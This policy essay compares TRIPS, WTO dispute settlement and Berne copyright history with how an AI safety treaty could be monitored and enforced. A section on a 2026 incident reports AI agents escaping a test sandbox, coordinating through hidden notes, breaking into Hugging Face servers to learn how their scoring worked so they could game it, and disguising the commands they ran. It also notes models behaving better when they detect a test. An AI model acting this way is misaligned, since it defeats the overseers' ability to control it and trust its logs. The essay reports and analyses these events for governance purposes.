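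*Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (2011), a Social Science Research Council study, examined prices, sellers and police work in countries including Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa rather than relying on industry estimates. Its researchers found little evidence that enforcement had reduced the overall supply of pirated goods. They put more weight on price, since a legal DVD in Brazil, Russia or South Africa cost five to ten times as much, relative to local incomes, as in the United States or Europe. The study did not compare these countries with similar ones that had no reforms, so it cannot show how much piracy there would have been under the old laws.

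Patent reforms had clearer effects. In *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?*, Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006) followed American multinationals through reforms in 16 countries between 1982 and 1999. After a reform, foreign subsidiaries paid their parent companies more for technology. The increase exceeded 30% among companies that had relied heavily on patents before the reform. The subsidiaries also spent more on research, which suggests that some of the increase reflected real technology transfer, although companies can set such payments partly to save tax. However, many of these countries were opening their economies at the same time, and some of the reforms came before TRIPS.

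In *Do stronger patent rights raise high-tech exports to the developing world?*, Ivus (2010) estimated how patent reforms under TRIPS affected trade. Former British and French colonies had often inherited fairly strong patent laws, so TRIPS required larger changes from countries without that history. Ivus used this difference to separate the effect of patent reform from other causes of trade growth. The reforms raised rich countries' exports of patent-sensitive goods to 18 developing countries by about $35 billion, or 8.6%. The data end in 2000, before some of the TRIPS deadlines, and countries that were never British or French colonies may have differed in other ways that affected trade.

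These studies suggest that new statutes influenced multinationals more than street sellers. A company deciding where to send its technology has lawyers who study each country's patent law and courts, while someone buying a pirated film mostly looks at the price. AI developers are more like the multinationals in this respect. But the multinationals were deciding how to use rights that benefited them, while a safety law would cost developers money that they might save by ignoring it.

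### Why an AI breach may have no witness

A developer that skips a safety test may leave no visible trace and no victim who could sue. Poor internal security is just as hard to see, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and may never reveal having the copy.

Independent researchers can test AI models on public sale and publish what they find, but they have no access to models that a company uses only internally. Their work is therefore only a partial counterpart to the private detection of intellectual property breaches.

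Arms control has faced a similar problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five sets of security agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons program while a party to it. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then visited and found violations. In both cases the first warning came from outside the official system, but in Iran inspectors had the right to follow it up.

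### Four proposals for checking on developers

#### Chip registries

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the factory until someone scraps it. Since a few companies make nearly all these chips, a government could start with their sales records. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty under which states would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. That limit leaves a wide margin, since a cluster of that size would need about 50 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

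Chips could also help confirm their own location. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it must be within 100 kilometers of that server, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device in Singapore, so the key has to be very well protected.

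A registry could reveal missing chips and large undeclared clusters. It would miss chips smuggled before it began, and it would not show what any chip was doing. The paperwork could start quickly, but location checks are less developed. Nvidia had built optional software for them by December 2025, and a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require them for exported chips.

#### Data center inspection

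A data center with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and on-site inspectors can count the chips. American and Russian inspectors did comparable work under the START nuclear treaties, which allowed short-notice visits, until Russia stopped inspections in 2022.

Checking what the chips have been computing is much harder. Under one approach, the developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would then choose some intervals at random, rerun the training for each, and see whether the results match. If the developer had misreported 1% of the intervals, checking 100 would give a 63% chance of catching at least one, and checking 300 would give a 95% chance.

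Such a check could expose a training run larger than the developer had declared. It would miss work at a hidden site, and it could not show whether the finished model was safe. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification method for the biological weapons treaty partly for that reason.

Inspectors could count chips now, but the more advanced methods need years of work, although rapid progress in AI may shorten that. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and interviews with staff. They think states could eventually rely on such a system, but in 2025 many of its parts did not exist or had not been seriously tested.

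#### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can look for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and bad behavior, which counting chips does not reveal. Evaluation is also the most developed of the four options, since companies already invite evaluators in. But evaluators can miss whatever a company does not show them, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Their access depends mostly on the company's consent, so a treaty would have to make it a right.

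#### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a skipped test or an ignored warning that no instrument could detect. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union opened a secure reporting channel for AI in November 2025, and its whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

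These protections already exist and cost little, but they have gaps. California's law mainly covers people whose job is to manage the most serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have less protection. No foreign law can protect someone who reveals a secret government project. The protections also don't help when employees fail to recognize a danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

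In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but gave them access to an internal store of software packages. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

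| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the store and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked some weaknesses and resumed testing |
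| 8–13 July | Escaped again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had a reason to look and the evidence on its own machines, so its discovery of the break-in resembles private detection in copyright. But it did not know from that discovery who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name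 of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That description is fair for 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using the store as a message board and let them continue. On 5 July staff responded, but treated the problem mainly as a software fault. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood why the message board mattered.

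### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited the evaluator METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so they could fool it.

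The investigators read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more than any outsider could have obtained without OpenAI's help. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model involved, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that, in choosing some of its wording, it considered the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

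The records were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Unlike a pirated book, an AI agent may be able to alter the evidence of a breach by editing the logs that inspectors rely on. Developers would need to keep those logs where the agents cannot access them.

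The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants next time, including the ability to run every model involved, complete records, staff interviews, and searches of training data for similar behavior.

### If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI would probably still have found the July intrusion into its own systems, because activity in those systems triggered the alert on 19 July. But the public might never have heard of it. OpenAI had known of escapes since May and described them publicly only after the attack on Hugging Face. On 6 July it told the company that makes the software store about a flaw, but such reports are normal practice, and this one need not have revealed how OpenAI's agents had behaved.

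The law might not have required OpenAI to disclose more. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, the European duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the main model in this attack was for internal research only. California requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it met that condition, and the state exempts individual reports from its public records law.

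Most of the four proposals would not have helped much. Every chip could have been registered, and an inspector counting them would have found nothing wrong. Whistleblower protection would have helped only if someone had thought the episodes dangerous enough to report. An evaluator working inside the company would have had the best chance of detecting the episodes, but only with access to the security alerts as well as the models' test scores.

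An AI agreement should require developers to report any model's escape from a test environment within days, even if the model is not for sale and nobody outside has been harmed. Evaluators would need access to the logs to check that developers were reporting everything. The agreement could also borrow from the TRIPS rule on manufacturing patents by having regulators presume a breach if a developer's logs were missing or altered, until the developer proved otherwise.

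## Dispute settlement and retaliation

A government can bring a WTO complaint that another has broken TRIPS. If it wins and the other country doesn't comply, it may get permission to retaliate. Under the old GATT, the accused country could stop a case by refusing to agree to it. Since 1995, a case goes ahead unless every member objects, including the one that brought it. This made the procedure much stronger than the Berne Convention's clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, which no country has used. But powerful states have often complied only when it suited them, and since December 2019 many losing countries have been able to block a ruling by appealing it, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals.

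### A complaint step by step

Brazil has begun a case against the American tariffs of July 2026. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the two governments held consultations on 25 September but failed to agree. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel, normally three trade experts who act as judges. The United States objected, which an accused country may do only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again.

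| Stage | What happens | Time the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments negotiate | 60 days, after which the complainant can ask for a panel |
| Panel | Experts hear both sides and rule | Six months, or nine at most |
| Appeal | Other judges review points of law | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Compliance | The loser changes its law or practice | Normally up to 15 months |
| Retaliation | Arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree | 60 days |

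The longest of these periods add up to about two years and seven months. In practice panels often take more than a year, and if the two sides disagree about whether the loser has complied, another panel may have to decide that first. Four disputes that involved intellectual property give an idea of the pace:

| Dispute | Complaint | Final ruling | Deadline to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community against the United States, on music in bars and shops | January 1999 | July 2000 | December 2001 |
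| Antigua against the United States, on online gambling | March 2003 | April 2005 | April 2006 |
| United States against China, on enforcement | April 2007 | March 2009 | March 2010 |
| European Union against China, on court orders in patent suits | February 2022 | July 2025 | October 2025 |

None of these complainants has actually retaliated.

WTO retaliation is meant to make a country comply, not to punish it. The penalty may not exceed the breach's annual harm, and it does not cover harm from before the deadline for compliance. Suppose a law costs foreign songwriters $10 million a year and the case takes five years. They lose $50 million that nobody repays, and the country faces no penalty if it repeals the law the day before retaliation starts. Delay also weakens the threat, because governments discount future losses. If a government values next year's dollar at 80 cents, as in the earlier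 model of linked agreements, postponing a penalty by five years cuts its present value to about a third.

### The American law on music in bars

In October 1998, the US Congress let many businesses play music from radio and television without paying songwriters. The exemption, part of the same act that extended American copyright terms by twenty years, covered restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet and shops smaller than 2,000. Larger ones also qualified if they had only a few loudspeakers and screens. An Irish songwriters' society sought action, and the European Community filed a complaint.

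The panel applied the three-step test, which allows exceptions to copyright only in "certain special cases". About 70% of American restaurants and bars and 45% of shops were small enough to qualify, so the panel found that the exemption was too broad to count as a special case. The United States did not appeal, but Congress left the law unchanged. The Europeans estimated their loss at about $25 million a year, but arbitrators put it at €1.22 million.

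In 2003 the United States agreed to pay $3.3 million into a fund for European musicians, covering the three years to December 2004. It paid for only those three years, and the exemption is still law despite the ruling. The European Community could have pressed for retaliation, but a penalty of €1.22 million a year was too small to justify a conflict with its largest trading partner.

### What "commercial scale" means

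TRIPS requires countries to prosecute willful piracy "on a commercial scale" but does not define the term. In 2007 Chinese prosecutors generally needed at least 500 illegal copies, or sales above a certain value, to bring a criminal case. China had lowered the copy threshold from 1,000 a few days before the United States complained. The United States argued that a shop with 499 pirated discs was still engaged in piracy on a commercial scale.

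The panel decided that "commercial scale" depends on what is typical for a particular product in a particular market. A few hundred copies might be typical for a street seller of films but not for a software distributor. The United States therefore had to show what was typical in China. The panel found its evidence, which included newspaper articles, insufficient, so China kept its thresholds.

The United States did win two other points. Chinese copyright law did not protect works the state had banned from publication, and customs officers could auction counterfeit goods after simply removing the fake trademark. China changed both rules by the March 2010 deadline.

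A powerful state may well comply with a ruling when the treaty is clear and compliance requires little of it. China could give banned works legal protection and still ban them. Prosecuting thousands of small sellers would have been expensive, but the treaty's vague wording let China avoid doing so.

### Antigua's right to suspend American copyright

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 90,000 people, won its WTO case against the American ban on foreign gambling websites. The United States kept the ban and announced in 2007 that it was withdrawing gambling from its WTO commitments. It compensated the European Union, Japan and Canada, among others, by opening other service markets to them, but did not reach a settlement with Antigua.

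Antigua wanted to retaliate, but tariffs on American goods would mainly have made food and machinery more expensive for Antiguans. WTO rules let a country retaliate under a different agreement from the one that was violated if retaliating under the same agreement would be impractical or ineffective. Antigua asked to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $3.44 billion a year. The United States put Antigua's loss at no more than $500,000. In December 2007 arbitrators set the amount at $21 million, largely because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its horse-race betting market. The WTO formally authorized the retaliation in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint.

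Antigua has never used the right. Other countries can refuse to import copies made under it, so Antigua would have had to sell most of them at home. To reach $21 million a year, it would have needed to sell an average of about $230 worth of American films, music and software per resident. The US government also warned that "government-authorized piracy" would hurt foreign investment and the chances of a settlement.

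The threat of WTO retaliation gives a medium-sized country some leverage over a powerful one, but a very small country gains little more than a legal victory. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and in 2010 announced retaliation worth $829 million, including $238 million in intellectual property and services. The United States then agreed to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year while the two sides negotiated, and in 2014 settled the case for another $300 million. Even then, Congress changed the subsidies only partly.

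### An appeals body without judges

Until December 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. WTO members appoint these judges by consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, and on 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. The last judge left in November 2020.

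A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, as Saudi Arabia did in the broadcasting case. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void" because nobody can hear the appeal, so the panel's ruling never becomes binding.

In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It accuses the Appellate Body of creating obligations that members never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint has some basis, since the judges did fill gaps in vague agreements, often in rulings against American duties on cheap imports. But closing the Appellate Body also freed the United States from rulings unrelated to those gaps. Abbott concludes more broadly that a small group of trade experts could never have controlled the main economic interests of the United States,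 the European Union and China.

In April 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Members promise to take appeals in disputes with one another to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, and to accept the result. By mid-2025 it had 57 members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 member states. They included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico and Switzerland, but not the United States or India.

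The arrangement will therefore not help Brazil with its new complaint. If the United States loses, it can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil could then retaliate without WTO permission, under a law it adopted in 2022 for this situation. The European Union has had a similar law since 2021.

Other governments avoid the problem by delaying the end of a case. A panel ruled in July 2026 on Turkey's measures against Chinese electric cars, but both countries have asked the WTO to put off adopting the report until 17 December while they talk. In October, members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by removing the right to appeal. Agreement looks distant, since Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress in any of the WTO's main negotiations by early October. It also reports that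 small delegations complained of too many meetings about reform.

### Chinese orders against foreign lawsuits

A mobile phone uses thousands of patented inventions, and patent owners and phone makers often disagree about the royalties. Suppose a European company sues a Chinese phone maker in Germany for using its patents without a license. From August 2020, Chinese courts issued orders that forbade patent owners to bring or continue such cases abroad. Owners who disobeyed faced fines of up to one million yuan (about €130,000) a day, which gave them a strong reason to drop their foreign cases and accept a royalty set in China.

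The European Union complained, and the panel rejected most of its claims, reasoning that TRIPS obliges China to protect patents in China and hardly covers what Chinese courts do to cases elsewhere. Both sides belonged to the new arrangement, so the European Union could appeal. The arbitrators reversed the main finding on 21 July 2025, 90 days after the appeal. They held that a member must not frustrate the protection that other members give under TRIPS, and they gave China 90 days to comply.

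The case shows that a powerful state can accept a binding appeal if it commits before it knows which cases it will lose. China probably also wanted the arrangement for its own complaints against others. However, the policy on court orders was largely unwritten, so outsiders will find it hard to confirm that China has dropped it. In January 2025 the European Union filed another complaint, about Chinese courts that set worldwide royalties without the patent owner's consent.

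The arbitrators' reasoning would be useful in an AI agreement. A country could keep its own safety law and still undermine another country's, for example by fining a developer that gave test results to foreign regulators. An AI treaty should explicitly prohibit such interference, since the panel and the arbitrators disagreed about whether TRIPS prohibits it.

### Complaints without a broken rule

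Trade law also allows "non-violation" complaints, in which a government argues that a lawful measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect. Suppose a country promises to cut its tariff on foreign cars from 20% to 5%, then gives its own carmakers a new subsidy that cancels out the cut. Even if the subsidy is legal, foreign carmakers have lost the benefit their governments negotiated. A comparable complaint under TRIPS might concern a country that grants a drug a full patent, then caps the drug's price at a tenth of what the company charges elsewhere.

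TRIPS barred non-violation complaints for its first five years, and from 2001 ministers kept renewing a promise not to file them. The promise lapsed when the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March 2026 without deciding whether to allow them.

The moratorium on TRIPS non-violation complaints lapsed largely because of a separate dispute over customs duties. The United States wanted a permanent ban on duties on downloads and other electronic transmissions, and negotiators had long traded the two issues against each other. Brazil and Turkey blocked the ban, according to Gervais (2026) in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, the American ambassador, Barloon (2026), recounts that 164 members supported a compromise to extend both moratoriums until the end of 2030, and two did not. The United States withdrew the offer after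 a meeting in May, and the next attempt also failed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Governments now disagree about whether members can file these complaints. Barloon told members that they could, but South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that the complaints remain inadmissible until ministers agree by consensus on how they would work. It notes that most members, including the European Union, Japan and Canada, have long considered them unsuitable for TRIPS. The text of TRIPS seems to favor the American reading. It excluded the complaints only for a fixed period and required consensus to extend that period, which suggests that the exclusion ends without consensus.

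Such a case would be hard to win because TRIPS does not guarantee sales, so a government would struggle to show which benefit it had lost. As of April 2026, nobody had fully litigated one under TRIPS. Gervais thinks a complaint about weak enforcement would be the most plausible, and expects governments to use the threat of a complaint mainly as leverage in negotiations. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) also expresses doubt that many cases will follow.

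American technology companies could become targets too. *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* (Kilic, 2026) warns that foreign governments might challenge the copyright exceptions that developers rely on to train AI models. The risk to the United States is limited, because Switzerland and the United States maintain that measures covered by a TRIPS exception are safe from such challenges, and because the United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. A small country that needs the American market could also appeal, but it would risk American tariffs.

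### Whether TRIPS needs the WTO

Abbott gives several reasons for expecting TRIPS standards to outlast the WTO. Governments rarely rewrite patent and copyright laws, because so many groups have a stake in them. Companies will still want protection for what they spend on research. New trade agreements also copy TRIPS rules, and copying can keep a rule in use without its original treaty. TRIPS itself, for example, adopted most of a 1989 treaty on chip designs that never came into force. Abbott compares standards that persist without the WTO to the customs of merchants, who follow shared rules because everyone they deal with expects it.

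Events since 2019 fit this argument. Countries have not rushed to repeal their patent laws, and they still routinely report on them. In November 2026, the TRIPS Council received notifications of laws from 11 members, finished reviewing Samoa's legislation and prepared to start on Vanuatu's, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

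The opposing view is that enforcement was what mattered. Abbott concedes that the threat of losing trade benefits gave TRIPS "teeth" that WIPO's treaties lacked. South Korea and Brazil changed their laws only after such threats. TRIPS standards have survived without a working appeals body since 2019, but this does not show that they can survive without pressure, because the United States has kept using its own tariffs and watch lists.

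One of Abbott's own examples supports the enforcement view. The United States might one day consider barring Chinese companies from owning American patents on security grounds. Abbott expects it to hold back mainly because China could cancel American companies' patents in return. China would not need a tribunal's approval to retaliate this way.

Both views are probably right about different stages. Pressure made many countries adopt the laws, and local companies that own patents and copyrights now help keep them in place. But the laws are the easiest part of the system to preserve. A government under less pressure can leave them in place while its police stop raiding pirates.

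An AI safety law would have fewer natural defenders than patent law does. Patent owners will go to court to keep the laws that protect them, but few AI developers would sue to keep a testing requirement. The public would benefit from the requirement, but most people would not notice its repeal. An AI treaty therefore could not count on national laws to survive as TRIPS standards have, at least until companies such as insurers and independent evaluators had a business interest in keeping those laws.

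### Copying the WTO for AI

The report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, recommends the WTO as a model for settling AI disputes. It praises the WTO's "binding arbitration" and proposes procedures that governments, companies, researchers and the public could all use.

The praise fits the WTO of 2015 better than the WTO of 2025, when the report appeared. If every member also had to approve an AI tribunal's judges, a country such as the United States or China could close the tribunal by blocking appointments whenever it began to lose cases. A treaty could let members appoint judges by majority vote, or keep each judge in office until a successor arrives. Either rule might make powerful states less willing to join, but a tribunal that any losing member can shut down gives the other members little protection.

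Opening the tribunal to companies and individuals would be a large change, since only governments can bring WTO cases. It would help people whose government will not act for them. But a wealthy developer could also sue a small country over a safety test, and the country might drop the test to avoid the cost. A safer rule would let companies and researchers submit evidence but allow only governments to file cases.

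The WTO's limit on the size of retaliation would also work badly. Arbitrators had to choose between estimates of $500,000 and $3.44 billion for Antigua's losses, even though the industry's revenues were known. Suppose a country allows the release of an untested model that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but if another expert puts the chance at one in 100,000, it is $100 million. Nobody could be confident which figure was right, so the treaty would do better to fix penalties in advance for each kind of breach.

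Slowness is the most serious problem. At the pace of the European Union's case against China, a complaint filed in January 2027 would produce a final ruling in June 2030. That ruling could still be useful if the complaint was that a country had no law requiring safety tests, since the country might well still lack one, but it would come far too late if the complaint concerned one dangerous model whose weights were already public.

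For emergencies, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report proposes joint procedures, rather than the WTO model, for suspending risky experiments, halting the use of a model and freezing funds. It cites the World Health Organization's emergency committee as a precedent. That committee can meet within days, but it only advises the organization's head, whose recommendations do not bind governments. The proposed powers go much further, and states would have to agree to them separately.

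International courts can sometimes act faster than the WTO. In September 2013 Russia seized a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship. On 21 October the Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an urgent order, and a month later the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and its crew in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia refused to take part in the case, but it let the crew leave in December under an amnesty and released the ship the following June. A month is fast enough for some AI disputes but too slow when a model could spread in an afternoon.

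### Disputes that can wait for a ruling

WTO-style procedures suit disputes over lasting policies that outsiders can examine and whose harm builds up slowly.

| Dispute | Would a slow ruling still help? |
|---|---|
| A country charges foreign developers more than local ones for the same test | Yes; the fees are public and money can correct the harm |
| A country's law leaves out a duty that the treaty requires | Yes, if other members can limit the danger in the meantime |
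| A leading state withholds computing time it promised to poorer countries | Yes; it can provide the time later |
| A country refuses to accept another's valid test results | Yes; the main loss is delayed sales |
| A country turns inspectors away from a data center | Rarely; it could remove the evidence before a ruling |
| A developer is training a model above an agreed limit | No; the training could finish within months |
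| A stolen model is already spreading | Only to decide who should pay |

For urgent breaches, a treaty could impose the penalty first and hold the hearing afterwards. If a country turned inspectors away, for example, suppliers could stop chip deliveries at once, and the country could then ask the tribunal to restore them. Under WTO rules, delay harms the complainant because the breach continues while the case goes on. Stopping deliveries first would shift that harm to the suspected country and give it a reason to let the inspectors in quickly. A supplier might invent a breach to hold back a competitor, so the tribunal would have to rule within weeks and make the supplier compensate the country for a false accusation.

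## Countries that stayed out, and what brought them in

A treaty's tribunal can judge only member states. The United States stayed out of the Berne Convention for the convention's first hundred years, and the Soviet Union never joined. Both countries reprinted foreign books freely for decades, and pressure from members explains only part of what later changed in each case.

### A century of free reprinting

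The rule that let Harper reprint *A Christmas Carol* dates from the first American copyright law, passed in 1790. *Copyright and Social Movements in Late Nineteenth-Century America* (Wilf, 2011) cites one publisher's 1820 estimate that about 70% of American book manufacture relied on British authors. Senator Henry Clay introduced the first bill to protect foreigners' copyright in 1837, after 55 British writers petitioned Congress. It failed, as did every similar bill for the next half century. *Property Right or Development Strategy?* (Meng, 2007) quotes a Senate committee that warned in 1873 of "unquestionable and permanent injury" to book manufacturers and of harm to education.

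American book publishers were the main opponents of international copyright from the 1830s. *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* (Rothchild, 2018) explains that they did not want to pay negotiated royalties to British authors, and were even more reluctant to compete with British publishers in the American market.

The large publishers had meanwhile found a private substitute for copyright, called the "courtesy of the trade". Khan describes it in a study paper for a British government commission, reprinted as *Report on Intellectual Property Rights* (2024). A firm paid a foreign author for early proofs, and the other leading firms left that book alone and threatened to undersell anyone who broke the custom. In 1865 a publisher asked a court to protect its share in an edition of Dickens. The right to publish the edition was worth about $30,000, but the court refused because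 Congress had decided that nobody could own a foreign author's work.

The custom collapsed in the 1870s and 1880s, when new firms ignored it and sold pirated novels for as little as ten cents, which gave the established publishers a reason to want a law.

| Group | Position for most of the century | What changed by 1891 |
|---|---|---|
| Established publishers | Mostly opposed | Cheap reprints were cutting into their profits |
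| American authors | Mostly in favor | They formed the American Copyright League, hired a lobbyist and gave public readings to raise money |
| Printers and typesetters | Opposed, for fear of losing work to Britain | The new bill guaranteed them the work |
| Supporters of cheap books | Opposed | Many still objected |

An 1884 bill would have given foreigners copyright without requiring them to print in America, but it failed. Henry Charles Lea, a historian from a Philadelphia publishing family, then drafted a bill that required American printing. He showed the draft to the authors' and publishers' leagues and the typesetters' union, and all three came to support it. Senator Jonathan Chace sponsored the bill, which became law on 3 March 1891. One observer remarked that the foreign authors had no representative in the negotiations.

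### What the printers got

The Chace Act protected foreign authors only if their countries gave Americans similar rights. These authors also had to register each book and deposit copies no later than the day it was published abroad, and the type had to be set in the United States. A famous novelist could arrange this in advance, but an unknown one often could not. If, for example, resetting a book's type cost $300 and the book was likely to earn $200 in America, no publisher would pay to reset it, and the book would not get an American copyright.

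George Haven Putnam, a publisher who had campaigned for the law, expected Congress to remove such restrictions within a few years, but the printing requirement lasted in some form for 95 years. In 1965 Ace Books sold *The Lord of the Rings* without Tolkien's permission, arguing that the authorized American publisher had lost the copyright by importing too many copies printed in Britain.

The requirement was the concession that won foreign authors protection in 1891, but it also helped keep the United States out of Berne, whose members agreed in 1908 to protect foreign authors without formalities. In April 1935 the Senate approved American membership, then withdrew its approval within days because Congress had not yet changed the copyright law.

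### Did the United States gain from copying?

American authors complained that reprints undercut their books. The historian William Prescott asked who would pay two dollars a volume for Prescott when Macaulay cost 75 cents. Khan tested this complaint using 2,658 book prices and about 1,500 profit margins from 1832 to 1858, together with data on 1,367 literary authors from 1790 to 1920.

Books by Americans sold for less than foreigners' books of similar type and production cost, so foreign reprints do not seem to have undercut them. The lack of copyright did not hurt publishers' profits. Khan also found no evidence that it discouraged Americans from becoming writers, and their royalties rose over time. Readers could buy European books cheaply. From this, Khan concludes that the country gained from piracy.

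Khan also concludes that the law changed when American interests did, which fits the history of bestselling fiction. Between 1790 and 1829, two-thirds of the writers of bestselling fiction in the United States were foreign. In 1895 Americans wrote two of the ten bestselling books, but by 1910 they wrote nine. As American authors became more successful, the country had more to gain from protection abroad and less to lose from paying foreigners.

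The evidence is good, but the price and profit data stop in 1858, before the ten-cent novels, and come largely from Ticknor and Fields, a Boston publisher of serious literature. They cannot show whether reprints hurt American authors later, when competition was fiercest. The jump in American bestsellers came after the 1891 law, so the law may have caused part of it, as Khan acknowledges. The study also measures gains to Americans without counting what foreign authors lost.

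Support from printers was probably the reason a copyright bill passed in 1891 after another had failed in 1884. Changing interests do not fully explain the timing, because American literature grew gradually.

### Protection without membership

Before 1891 some foreign authors got American copyright by finding an American co-author. The biologist T. H. Huxley did so with "a young Yankee friend", and an American publisher advised Kipling to hire a hack writer whose name would secure the copyright. Americans also found ways to get copyright in Britain. In 1868 the House of Lords upheld the British copyright of the American novelist Maria Cummins, who had stayed in Montreal, then under British rule, while a London firm published her book.

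Berne's rule on first publication protected works from non-member countries throughout the union if they were published in a member country on the same day as at home. American publishers therefore brought out editions in London or Toronto at the same time as in New York. This gave them most of the benefits of Berne for the price of a small foreign edition, so they had little reason to lobby for membership.

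Canadians particularly resented this unequal treatment. Canada belonged to the Berne Union through Britain, so it had to protect an American novel published in Toronto at the same time as in the United States, but a Canadian novelist had to have the type set in the United States to get copyright there.

Britain took up the complaint, and on 20 March 1914 Berne's members signed a protocol that let them limit this route. If an outside country did not adequately protect a member's authors, that member could restrict its protection of that country's authors, even those who had published first within the union. The protocol was clearly aimed at the United States, though it did not name the country.

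Canada appears to be the only member that ever used the protocol, and the United States stayed out for another 75 years. Britain had the most to gain from American membership, but by then its successful authors were earning royalties in America and could have lost them in a dispute. The countries that would gain most from a holdout joining often find it hardest to punish, because they also have the most to lose from a dispute with it.

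### A less demanding treaty as a bridge

After the Second World War, the United States exported large numbers of books and films and wanted better protection for them, but it did not want to rewrite its own copyright law. The Universal Copyright Convention, adopted in 1952 under UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, was a compromise.

| | Berne Convention, 1948 text | Universal Copyright Convention, 1952 text |
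|---|---|---|
| Minimum term for books | Author's life plus 50 years | Generally the author's life plus 25 years |
| Formalities | None for foreign works | A © notice with the owner's name and the year satisfies them for foreign works |
| Moral rights | Required | Not required |
| Translations | The author controls them | A country may license them after seven years if no translation has appeared |

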